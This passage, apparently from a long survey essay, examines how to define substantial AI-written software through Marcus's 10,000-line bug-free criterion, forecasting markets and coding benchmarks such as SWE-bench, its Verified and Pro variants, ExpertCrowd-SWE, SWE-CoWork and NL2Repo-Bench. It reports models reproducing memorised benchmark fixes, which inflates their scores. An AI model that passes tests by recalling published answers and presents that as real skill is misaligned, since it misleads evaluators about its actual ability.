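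The criterion also applies the 10,000-line threshold to the AI system's code instead of the task. If a good developer would need 7,000 lines for a program, an AI system that also writes 7,000 does not meet the criterion, while one that pads the program to 11,000 does. A better test would use tasks for which competent human solutions exceed 10,000 lines and accept a solution of any length.

The specification clause allows either a written specification or interactions with a non-expert. An expert may therefore write the specification, and its level of detail then matters a great deal. A reader of Astral Codex Ten contrasted a request to "write me a program that does X" with a list of five hundred requirements, and asked whether the AI could seek clarification from the user. Another reader replied that, in much software development, working out the requirements is harder than writing the code.

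The amount of detail in a request also changes what counts as a bug. If someone asks for a spreadsheet program in one sentence, a crash is clearly a bug, but a missing currency format is not, since nobody asked for one. If the request lists five hundred requirements, failing to meet any of them is a bug. A vague request therefore makes "bug-free" easier to satisfy, and judges could make the item easy or hard by choosing a vague or detailed document.

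A non-expert user may not notice the AI system's mistakes. A shopkeeper who asks for stock-keeping software can see that a button is missing, but probably not that two simultaneous sales can corrupt the stock count. The system has to find such errors itself. If an engineer first builds a set of tests for it, the judges have to decide whether the program still came from interactions with a non-expert. The bet allows ten person-weeks per task, which could include that kind of help.

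The library exclusion has at least three readings. The strictest bans libraries altogether, which would rule out the way almost everyone writes software. A moderate reading allows them but counts only newly written lines towards the 10,000. The loosest excludes only programs that do little besides connect existing components. An online shop built on a web framework and a payment library, with 12,000 lines of new code for stock, discounts and returns, would fail the strict reading but pass the moderate one. It would probably pass the loosest too, though a judge could say that much of the new code only connects existing components. In 2022, a reader of Marcus took the criterion to exclude libraries and asked whether the AI had to write the code in one go.

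Code that an AI system has memorised raises a related problem. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress*, two people judging whether AI had met an old milestone for writing Python code initially disagreed over a clause saying that the system would be given only a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard sorting method. Models such as Codex had trained on public code that contained quicksort. Similarly, an AI system could reproduce most of a library from memory without importing it, and the result would contain no glue code but a lot of existing code.

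### Whether "bug-free" is a fair demand

One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected in 2022 that humans cannot consistently write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from natural-language specifications either, certainly not without testing. Someone else suggested interpreting the standard charitably, as ruling out only bugs that make the program essentially non-functional, but added that humans sometimes fail at that too, at least on the first try.

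Others thought even the charitable version was vague. One said they regularly used software that mostly worked but was surprisingly broken in specific cases. Another comment was that a sharp definition of "bug-free" would probably run to 10,000 lines itself. This is a serious problem for the criterion, because a bug is a departure from what the program should do, and fully stating what a large program should do takes nearly as much detail as the program.

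The sceptics' best reply compares programming to arithmetic. Most people make mistakes when they multiply ten-digit numbers by hand, even though they understand every step, but a computer that can do each step should be able to do all of them without mistakes. On this view, an AI system that writes small pieces of code as well as a competent programmer should be able to assemble 10,000 correct lines without the slips people make when tired or distracted. If it can't, it probably understands the small pieces less well than it seems to.

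The reply works well for slips, such as an off-by-one error or a forgotten check for an empty list. An AI system can reread its code and run tests for hours without losing concentration, so we can reasonably expect it to make fewer slips than a person. But many bugs come from misunderstanding what the program should do. For example, a specification may allow customers to return goods within 30 days but leave unclear whether the period starts at purchase or delivery. An AI system can't resolve this just by being careful, and it may guess wrong, as a good programmer could. Multiplication doesn't have this ambiguity, because the problem fully determines the answer.

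The coding item in Marcus's letter is also stricter than the definition of AGI it was supposed to put into practical terms. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a human's. A system as reliable as a good programmer meets that definition but fails the coding item, which requires bug-free code. Requiring no more bugs than a competent human team produces would match the definition better. "Bug-free" still makes sense as a test of something stronger, such as whether people can use AI-written software without anyone checking it, but few human-written programs would pass.

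The judges of the bet may be lenient. When a reader of Marcus and Brundage asked how AI should handle films whose meaning is ambiguous even to people, one of the bettors replied that the judges had broad discretion and that nobody expected machines to be magic. Judges who took the same attitude to software would excuse bugs caused by ambiguous requirements, though probably not careless ones.

### How Manifold's version lowered the bar

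Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* covers the same item, but its creator decided that the original wording was unusable. The question keeps the line count, sets the deadline at the end of 2029 and changes most of the rest.

| Condition | Marcus's wording | Manifold's wording | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | None | No more than in a human's implementation | Much lower |
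| Libraries | Glued-together library code does not count | As much use as human programmers normally make | Lower |
| Kind of program | Not stated | Typical projects are enough | Lower, if the original covers specialised software |
| Procedure | Specification or a non-expert user | Follow-up questions, tests and multiple submissions are acceptable | Lower than a one-attempt reading |
| Length | More than 10,000 lines | At least 10,000 lines | Practically the same |

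The author called "bug-free" silly and untestable, and replaced it with a comparison to a human's program. The author also dropped the library rule because it was unclear what Marcus meant by it, and wondered whether he wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, the language closest to a processor's own instructions.

The author defined the kind of program by what programmers at a company such as Google or Amazon can do, and gave no separate reason for this choice. The AI must manage small to medium projects that a median programmer there could do, but it need not manage work that only research-level programmers there can do. The author's examples of sufficient tasks are a website, a data structure library and standard machine-learning workflows. The AI may fail at tasks such as writing highly secure code or an efficient optimising compiler, although AI agents have since written working compilers.

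After this change, the criterion hardly depends on how much expertise a program takes to write. The wholesaler's record-keeping software described earlier would probably qualify. Someone who thinks of non-trivial software as databases, compilers and cryptography would learn little from a positive result.

The comparison with a human is easier to apply than "bug-free", but it still takes work. A strict comparison needs a human-written program of the same kind, a search for bugs in both programs, and a way to weigh bugs against each other. If the human version has fifteen misaligned menus and the AI version has two bugs that delete data, the AI version has fewer bugs but is worse. The author recognized this problem and said that weighing small bugs against significant ones would come down to a subjective impression of which program was better.

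So the outcome depends on the author's judgment, which a related question by the same person suggests is somewhat strict. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* described a system that takes tasks in natural language and does the work of a new graduate. It would edit code, write tests, submit changes for review and discuss them with managers. The question resolved NO in January 2026, although coding agents could already do several of these steps.

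### The "sophisticated" 2,000-line program

A threshold of 2,000 lines is lower on paper, but one Manifold question added so many other requirements that the length was a minor part of the difficulty. Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able...* came from Logan Zoellner, who uses language models for programming every day. The program had to have:

- at least 2,000 lines of code
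- multiple user interfaces
- several types of object that it stores, retrieves and modifies in a database
- multiple threads running at the same time
- behaviour that depends significantly on what is in the database
- a function that combines the output of several cutting-edge AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old

The AI would get a design document of at most 3,000 words and write the whole program without human help. It could make any number of attempts but had to identify the successful version itself. Zoellner also had to be able to use the model for less than $50.

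These conditions test different things. Requiring threads and a database makes it more likely that the parts of the program interact, which a line count alone doesn't ensure. The rule about attempts makes picking out the good attempt part of the task, so a system that succeeds once in ten tries must also identify the success. Under the 30-day rule, the code for running one of the models probably appeared after the AI system's training, so the system has to learn an unfamiliar interface from documentation. That skill is useful in real programming, but it has little to do with how substantial the program is. A system could build an excellent 2,000-line database application and still fail because it misread the instructions for a new image generator.

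The question's text changed repeatedly. Zoellner first mentioned a 500-word prompt in the comments, then decided from recent experience that this was too short and announced a new limit of "3000 words/500 lines". In context, both figures probably refer to the length of the prompt, but Manifold's automatic summary recorded the change as a requirement for at least 500 lines of code. The main text still gave 2,000 lines, so the question ended up with two thresholds for program length.

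Traders kept finding gaps in the rules. One pointed out that Zoellner's example, a game similar to the commercial hit Genshin Impact, was impossible in 2,000 lines, and Zoellner replied that it was only an illustration. Another noticed that someone could refine a prompt over many attempts, then submit the final version as if it had worked the first time. Zoellner ruled that out in April 2025, and said in July that violations would be identified by professional judgement. Zoellner also promised to be extremely generous to the AI if the result was close, but reserved the right to add implied requirements, such as a usable interface.

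The comments include a rare attempt to track progress in lines of code. In 2025 Zoellner reported that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could consistently write about 250 lines before it began to make syntax errors, ignore instructions and repeat mistakes. Zoellner recalled that GPT-4 managed about 50 lines when it came out, and the original GPT-3.5 Turbo only one or two. Three doublings from 250 lines would reach 2,000. Another trader claimed to have produced projects of about 1,000 lines from a single request with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

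The tools may explain part of this fourfold difference. An agent that edits several files and runs the program after each change can correct syntax errors that would ruin a long answer written in one go. The projects probably differed too, because Zoellner was trying prompts like the one in the question. Neither figure measures what a model can do in general.

An early version of the question stood at 53 percent on Manifold. Shortly before the deadline the figure was 12 percent, and one participant concluded from the market and personal experience that the answer was no. The fall reflects disappointment with the models of 2025, stricter rules and less time left. The low figure is not evidence that AI was unable to write an ordinary 2,000-line program.

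### Metaculus forecasts before and after 2022

Well before Marcus's letter, Metaculus asked *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016). The 170 forecasters gave a median date of 16 November 2026 and put a quarter of the probability before 27 March 2023. The question resolved to 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median and about 20 months before the lower quartile.

That summer, OpenAI's Codex still failed most of HumanEval's short problems on the first attempt, so it was far from able to write 10,000 lines without bugs. The result would have badly misled anyone who had read the question's title as a forecast about substantial software.

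The wider record does not show that forecasters generally underestimate AI, despite the early date in this case. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions about when some AI event would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. But when most questions concern distant events, the first to resolve are mostly those whose events happen early. Dillon therefore also counted the questions that forecasters had thought at least 75 percent likely to resolve by then. Only two of these five had resolved. Overall, the evidence weakly suggested that forecasters expected progress too soon.

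LordNPython (2023), a Metaculus user, opened *When will a free and public AI be able to write working...* in June 2023, with a minimum program length of 50,000 lines. Thirty-eight forecasters took part, and the community forecast was 28 July 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 25 June 2024, so it has no official answer.

Its title differs from Marcus's wording in two ways. A "working" program can have bugs, so the standard of correctness is much lower even though the program is five times as long. "Free and public" adds a commercial condition. If the only systems that could write such programs charged a subscription, the answer would still be "not yet".

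In 2022, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett turned Marcus's five tests into forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. The title of the Metaculus question on the 10,000-line coding test keeps the words "reliably" and "bug-free", and the deadline is 2030. The forecast was 90 percent in autumn 2024 and later reached 95 percent.

Metaculus's 95 percent is surprising next to the 80 percent on Manifold in 2025, because Manifold's question is easier and should have at least as high a probability. Any system that reliably writes bug-free programs of that length also writes programs with no more bugs than a human's, and the two deadlines are practically the same. Metaculus forecasters may not expect anyone to apply "bug-free" literally, or Manifold traders may have little reason to correct a price when the bet pays out years later, a weakness of long-running markets raised in the discussion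 on Astral Codex Ten. Either way, 95 percent is not a reliable estimate of the chance that AI will write literally bug-free software.

### The coding item in late 2026

The Marcus–Brundage bet has about a year left. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, jessicata judged this prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. A commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass the coding task too, since 10,000 lines is not a lot in some languages.

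Length is no longer the main obstacle. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, without access to the original code. But the model's task was to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program. A person who wants new software from a written description has no such program to compare it with, and passing tests doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs.

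Skilled guidance is still important on new projects. In an August 2026 post, the developer Simon Willison quoted Paul Dix, co-founder of the database company InfluxData, who writes that AI can produce highly complex and sophisticated software and keep refining it until it works, if someone can build a verification system and give proper direction (Willison, 2026). An expert can do both, so Dix's claim fits the written-specification route in Marcus's criterion. A non-expert usually can't build the verification system, so the AI system would have to supply it when working with one.

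## SWE-bench and its successors: small changes in large codebases

The bets require a new program of a certain length, but SWE-bench requires changes to existing programs. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released it in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the algebra system SymPy. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that somebody filed on GitHub and the project's developers later resolved. The AI system gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

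### Provenance in place of a size threshold

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes). They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, provided that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. They set no minimum size for the change. A task counted as real software work because a user had the problem and a maintainer accepted the solution.

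Grading uses the projects' own tests, which the AI system never sees. One set, the fail-to-pass tests, fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. A second set passes both before and after the fix, and catches changes that break something else. A system solves a task only if every test in both sets passes.

The tasks come from fixes that maintainers accepted, so nobody invented them to suit a language model. They can still be small, since maintainers also accept single-character fixes.

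*The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 initially solved about 1.7 percent of the tasks when a search step picked the files for it to read. SWE-agent, which gave the model a better way to browse files and run commands, reached about 12.5 percent. Because the required fixes were the same, this jump suggests that much of the early difficulty was in finding the right code and checking the result. The best systems passed 50 percent on a curated subset by late 2024 and 70 percent by late 2025.

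### Repository size and change size

The SWE-bench repositories average about 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, excluding tests. The reference solutions, which are the projects' own fixes, edit an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, or about one line in 13,000.

Whether a SWE-bench task meets the 10,000-line threshold from the bets depends on whether the size of the repository or the size of the edit counts. The average repository is far above the threshold, but even the largest reference solution, at 5,888 edited lines, is below it. Someone could describe the same result as AI maintaining 400,000-line codebases or writing 33-line patches.

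Many fixes are much smaller than the average. In one Django task, the bug report says that the username validator accepts a name with a newline at the end. The project's developers changed the same pattern in two places:

```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

In Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, while `\Z` matches only at the end of the string. Django's size adds almost no difficulty here, because the bug report includes the validator's name and a text search finds the file in seconds.

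A codebase's size matters more when a bug's symptom appears far from its cause. Suppose a spreadsheet program shows a wrong total only after someone undoes a deletion. A developer may have to read the undo code, the recalculation code and the code that stores cells before changing one line. The work would then be greater than the length of the fix suggests but less than the length of the repository suggests, since most of the program is still irrelevant.

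Chen and colleagues' complexity figures for SWE-bench cover the whole classes around each fix, so they are better evidence of the complexity of the code an AI system has to read than of the code it has to write.

### The time labels in SWE-bench Verified

Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python, had three of them independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and drew the 500 from that pool.

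The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. They chose from four time bands, each with an example.

| Estimated time | Example in the reviewers' instructions | Share of the 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding assertions to a function | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 52% |
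| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 8% |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs real research and over 100 changed lines | under 1% (3 tasks) |

Two fifths of the tasks in the best-known test of AI software engineering fall in the range for which the reviewers' example is a trivial change. Another half are small changes. Only 45 tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, so the benchmark contains almost nothing relevant to someone who defines non-trivial as "a day's work or more".

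These labels are estimates by people who read the issue and the finished fix; nobody timed an engineer doing the work. A bug can look like a ten-minute job to someone who has already seen the fix. The estimates also exclude the hours needed to learn a large repository, so the bands mostly describe the change itself. An engineer new to Django might need an afternoon for the username fix, nearly all of it spent setting up the project and learning its conventions.

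The quality check also made the benchmark easier. Reviewers estimated that about 78 percent of the original tasks would take under an hour, compared with 91 percent of those in Verified. Longer tasks have more requirements that could be missing from the issue and more behaviour that could be tested incorrectly, so filtering for clear, fairly graded tasks removes a larger share of them.

### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

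OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

Many of the remaining failures were caused by faulty tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives this function another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests check features that the description leaves out.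 One SymPy change fixed three separate issues, but the task describes only one and the tests check all three.

The other reason is that the models' training data included the answers. The issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for signs that they had memorised tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced the new pattern and the line numbers of the change when given only the ID of the username task. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that a later version of Django had introduced it.

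Later scores make this problem more obvious. *From Repositories to Training Environments*, a November 2026 paper about training coding agents, lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0 percent on Verified, or 480 tasks solved and 20 failed. Even if all 20 failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed at least 62 tasks whose tests or descriptions reviewers had found seriously flawed. It may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from the conventions of the code, but it is at least as likely that it had memorized the published fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

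The scores are still informative about small changes. Claude Opus 5 failed 20 tasks, so even if all of those were among the 45 that take an hour or more, it solved the other 25. The memorisation problem makes it hard to say how well the model would do on similar bugs in unpublished code.

### SWE-bench Pro and its ten-line minimum

In 2025, Xiang Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro because the fixes in earlier tasks were small. They pointed out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified needed only one or two changed lines. SWE-bench Pro excludes edits of ten lines or fewer. Its average reference solution changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench. The researchers say its tasks may take a professional hours or days.

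A ten-line minimum removes the username fix and many like it. It also removes small fixes that are hard to find, such as a one-line change that took someone two days to work out and stops two threads from overwriting each other's data. Yet it keeps a change that only adds eleven country codes to a list.

Other researchers who wanted large changes picked different numbers. *ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, describes a "large-change" subset of Pro in which each reference solution touches at least four files or 150 lines. For SWE-rebench, another collection of GitHub tasks, the paper uses a minimum of three files or 100 lines, which 216 of 860 tasks meet. A 120-line change to one file would therefore count as large in SWE-rebench but not in Pro. Because either condition is enough, renaming a variable on one line in each of four files would count as large in both.

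Scores on Pro are lower than on Verified:

| Model | Verified | Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% | 16.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 64.6% | 31.6 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6% | 67.7% | 17.9 points |

*From Repositories to Training Environments* is the source of all six scores. The two models that are tied on Verified are almost 15 points apart on Pro, and Qwen3.8-Max overtakes one of them. Pro's larger changes may not be the only reason for these differences, because Pro also uses other repositories and several programming languages, and models had memorised less of it. When OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, it reported that no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

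SWE-bench Pro also turned out to have many faulty tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and an audit estimated that roughly 30 percent of the tasks were broken. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. Strict tests and missing requirements cause good solutions to fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete ones pass. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, low coverage was the most common problem the engineers reported. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so subtracting 30 percent does not correct for them.

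The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Requiring larger changes does not prevent this, since a 107-line change is no harder to copy than a two-line one.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE and selection for difficulty

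After these audits, several groups paid engineers to write new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 such tasks from the freelance network Toptal. They cover 87 open-source projects, from databases to compilers, in 11 languages. Each engineer knew the codebase and wrote the request as a senior engineer would assign it, stating the goal and leaving the method open. The median request has 148 words. The median reference solution changes 471 lines in 4.5 files, and half of the solutions change between 270 and 808 lines. These line counts include both added and removed lines, so a rewritten line counts twice.

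Reviewers rejected three submissions because the task or the repository was too small, but the researchers give no minimum line count. They are more explicit about what should make a task hard, such as combining information from several modules, following undocumented conventions visible in the code, or making early decisions that affect later steps. The difficulty must not come from a fact that the task's author withheld. These criteria are closer than a line count to what DeRemer and Kron meant by programming in the large.

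The grading also differs from SWE-bench's. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, and a solution earns the weights of the criteria it meets. If it fails a criterion that the task's author marked as essential, its score cannot exceed a cap, for example 0.60. Fourteen tasks also set conditions, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone, and a solution that breaks one scores zero.

The researchers ran each of seven models five times on every task. The results for the two leaders depend heavily on which pass rule one prefers:

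| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Attempts with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once in five attempts | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five attempts | 9 | 15 |

A newspaper could report that Claude Opus 5.5 does two thirds of substantial engineering work, or that it reliably finishes 9 percent of it. GPT-6 Astra is better for a user who needs every attempt to be right. The inference budget also affects the figures. Each attempt could take up to 1,000 steps. The researchers excluded and reran any that reached this limit or the output limit, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. Counting those 27 as failures would have lowered its score a little.

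Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks for being difficult for current models, so neither 67 percent nor 9 percent applies to engineering work in general. Suppose engineers write 300 tasks of similar size and a model completes 200. A benchmark made of the 100 it failed would give that model a score near zero, although it can do two thirds of the work. Selecting tasks with a different model might have produced a different benchmark. The selection at Toptal was surely less extreme, since the best models earn most of the available credit, but the scores have the same bias.

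Such a threshold rises as models improve. If the researchers select a new set in 2027 and the best model again gets 67 percent, the tasks will be harder than those of 2026, and the equal scores will not show that models have improved. The threshold is a milder version of the circular definition of "non-trivial" as "beyond current systems". A request for 471 lines of changes to a database engine is equally substantial whether or not a model can complete it.

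Choosing difficult tasks helps to compare models. Four models scored within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, another set of newly written tasks, but the same four were spread across 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Different grading and tools probably explain part of the wider spread.

Another risk is that the tasks that look hardest are broken. OpenAI audited tasks in Verified that a strong model kept failing and found that more than half were faulty. To guard against this, Vrdoljak and colleagues accepted a task only if the reference solution got full marks and an unchanged repository got none, and a senior engineer checked each one. For 35 tasks, they also confirmed that the grader accepts a different correct solution. The other 65 lack this check, the one that would have caught the `get_annotation` problem.

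### SWE-CoWork and requirements spread among colleagues

All of the benchmarks above put the request in one place. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) instead presents 101 assignments in which the AI system has to find out what to build. Each uses a real repository and a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and know different things. The system receives a short handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions and write the code. Hidden tests then grade the result.

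The assignments are also much larger than SWE-bench tasks. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that the average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files. The AI system gets eight hours, while the COCOMO formula for small teams on familiar work gives about seven and a half person-months for that much code, though it assumes a new program.

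The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63 percent of the fail-to-pass tests. But an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass, so they completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments. No other model completed more than one.

To test whether the scattered requirements were the cause, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and a weaker model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of passed tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but the number of completed assignments stayed the same.

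That is surprising. If tests passed or failed independently and each assignment had between five and six, a 63 percent pass rate would give roughly 8 percent complete assignments, and a 79 percent pass rate would give about 28 percent. With only 101 assignments, the 8 percent figure has a plausible range of 4 to 15 percent, so a small improvement might have gone unnoticed, but an increase to 28 percent would not. Even with a full specification, nearly every assignment must still have at least one failing test.

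The detailed analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 supports the same conclusion. The model sent 93 percent of its first questions about a work item to the right person, but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it often never asked again (153 of 450 cases, according to Cornelißen), which is a coordination failure. But in 56 percent of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, the model knew the requirement and had implemented it wrongly or not at all. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 failed their tests.

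So the 8 percent figure is mostly evidence about finishing large changes completely. It is weaker evidence that AI systems can't work with colleagues.

### Whether coordination belongs in the definition

The best argument for including coordination is that large software projects rarely start with a complete specification. Somebody has to discover, for example, that the sales department and the warehouse mean different things by "delivered", and a program that ignores the difference is useless however good its code is. A system that can only work from a finished specification leaves people to discover such differences.

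But coordination can be difficult even when the software is trivial. A one-line change to the text of a bank's website may require approval from the legal, marketing and compliance departments, while an expert can write a compiler alone. Using coordination as a condition for substantial software would therefore exclude the compiler and might include the website change.

Experiments in which AI agents work together also suggest that coordination is a separate skill. *CooperBench* (2026) compares two agents that each add one feature to the same code with one agent that adds both. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half the rate of the single agent. The features were the same, so the extra failures came from dividing the work. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may cooperate better.

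It therefore seems better to report coordination separately, as part of how much a task specifies in advance, because a two-line fix is no larger when three people must approve it. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) does this with 246 SWE-bench issues turned into team tasks. It gives separate scores for whether the code passes the original tests, whether the team followed the required process and whether it respected the limits each person had set. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) goes further and tests a whole simulated workday of company tasks and a project shared between departments. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of these workdays correctly, a result that is useful for judging an AI colleague but not for measuring the size of a program.

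Coordination between parts of the software does belong in the definition of non-trivial software. If an online shop and its payment service are in separate repositories, a new kind of discount may require matching changes in both. Sun (2026) collected 171 real changes of this kind in *CrossSWE* and checked that changing only some of the repositories was not enough. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5 percent, and inconsistencies between repositories were the most common type of failure. The highest success rate on the 120 similar tasks in *WideSWE* (2026) was 42.5 percent. Even with all the requirements and no colleagues to coordinate with, an AI system doing these tasks has to work out which parts of the software depend on each other and keep them consistent.

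## NL2Repo-Bench and NL2Repo-Pro: building a repository from an empty directory

An AI system that fixes a bug in Django works within a structure that people have developed over years. In from-scratch construction, it starts with an empty directory and has to write the whole program. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, object to tests like SWE-bench because the architecture, dependencies and build system exist before the AI system begins. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeNovoSWE*, compare repairs to a maintainer's local edits and whole-repository tasks to an architect's work. On this view, successful repairs, however many, can't show that an AI system can build substantial software.

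An agent that builds a spreadsheet program from an empty directory has to decide:

- how to divide the program into files and modules
- what the modules pass to each other, and what their functions are called
- which existing packages to use
- what to write first
- how to package the program so that it installs on another machine
- how to test it, and when to stop

*TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) used detailed specifications of 165 applications to compare how well agents write programs and how well they write tests. The agents' programs passed 82 percent of the reference tests, but their test suites caught fewer than 60 percent of the errors deliberately planted in working versions of the applications.

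Work on existing repositories can also be a substantial test, so the argument for building from scratch goes too far if it excludes such work. Making matching changes across several repositories requires programming in the large, and existing code may have undocumented conventions to discover, which an empty directory does not. But a benchmark made only of repairs leaves most of the decisions in the list untested.

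### NL2Repo-Bench and its first year

Researchers at ByteDance and several universities released *NL2Repo-Bench* in December 2025. In each of its 104 tasks, an agent gets one document and has to rebuild a real open-source Python library without seeing the library's code or tests.

The researchers chose libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines. They set the minimum to exclude trivial projects and the maximum to exclude systems too large for the context windows of current agents (the amount of text a model can work with at once). The upper limit therefore depends on the AI systems of 2025, not on what makes software substantial. Each library also needed a test suite that it passed, activity within the past three years and at least ten GitHub stars, the same minimum that Munaiah and colleagues tested.

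The difficulty levels depend on the size of the original library. The scores below are for the best system in the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

| Level | Lines in the original library | Tasks | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 1,500 | 26 | 51.8% |
| Medium | 1,500 to 4,000 | 46 | 44.5% |
| Hard | 4,000 or more | 32 | 25.1% |

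At most 32 of the 104 libraries could meet the 10,000-line threshold from the bets, and the true number is probably much smaller.

The researchers grade each task by running the library's original tests on the agent's code. The score is the share of tests passed, averaged over all tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.2 percent in Claude Code and just under 40 percent in two other agent programs. It rebuilt only three or four libraries completely. The older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37 percent but completely rebuilt five libraries, the most of any model.

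Some of the low scores had little to do with programming. GPT-5 averaged 21.7 percent, and in 84.5 percent of its tasks it never declared the work finished. It typically set up part of the library and then waited for a user to confirm that it should continue, but the benchmark has no user. The same model might have produced a much better library if someone had told it to continue.

Eleven months later, *From Repositories to Training Environments* listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.3 on NL2Repo-Bench, nearly double the first record. GPT-5.6 Sol had 56.8 and Qwen3.8-Max 55.9. Complete libraries were much rarer. *E2E-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 fully solved 23 of the 104 tasks (22.1 percent) with no network access, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight. The two papers used different settings, but the gap is far too wide for that to be the main reason. Claude Opus 5 usually gets most of a small library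 right but leaves something broken.

Size does not explain why complete solutions are so rare. The tasks in *E2E-SWE* have a median of 7,360 lines, well above NL2Repo-Bench's median, yet all 13 models fully solved a larger share of them. The original test suites may be part of the reason, since upstream developers wrote them for their own code. Mismatches with the function signatures or class attributes that the tests require were a common failure in the first round.

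### What "from scratch" leaves to the agent

To prevent such failures, the NL2Repo-Bench document has to be very detailed. It averages 18,800 tokens and lists the required packages and the expected directory structure. It also describes the library's classes and functions with their signatures, which annotators compiled with the help of a program that scans the original code. NL2Repo-Bench criticises an earlier benchmark, Commit0, for supplying the project structure and function signatures, but its own document supplies much of the same information in prose. Although the directory starts empty, the document already settles several of the decisions listed above.

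Yang and colleagues compare the starting points of several benchmarks that all count as from-scratch construction:

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What it has to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Interface specification and code skeleton | The missing implementation of a Python library |
| RepoZero | Interface specification and empty directory | A reproduction in another programming language |
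| NL2Repo-Bench | Written specification and empty directory | A Python library |
| RepoGenesis | Requirements and a dependency file | A deployable web service |
| Zero2Repo | Requirements document, interface contract and empty directory | A complete repository with its own packaging |

These differences matter even when the finished programs are equally long. Suppose that a spreadsheet program has 10,000 lines in 500 functions.

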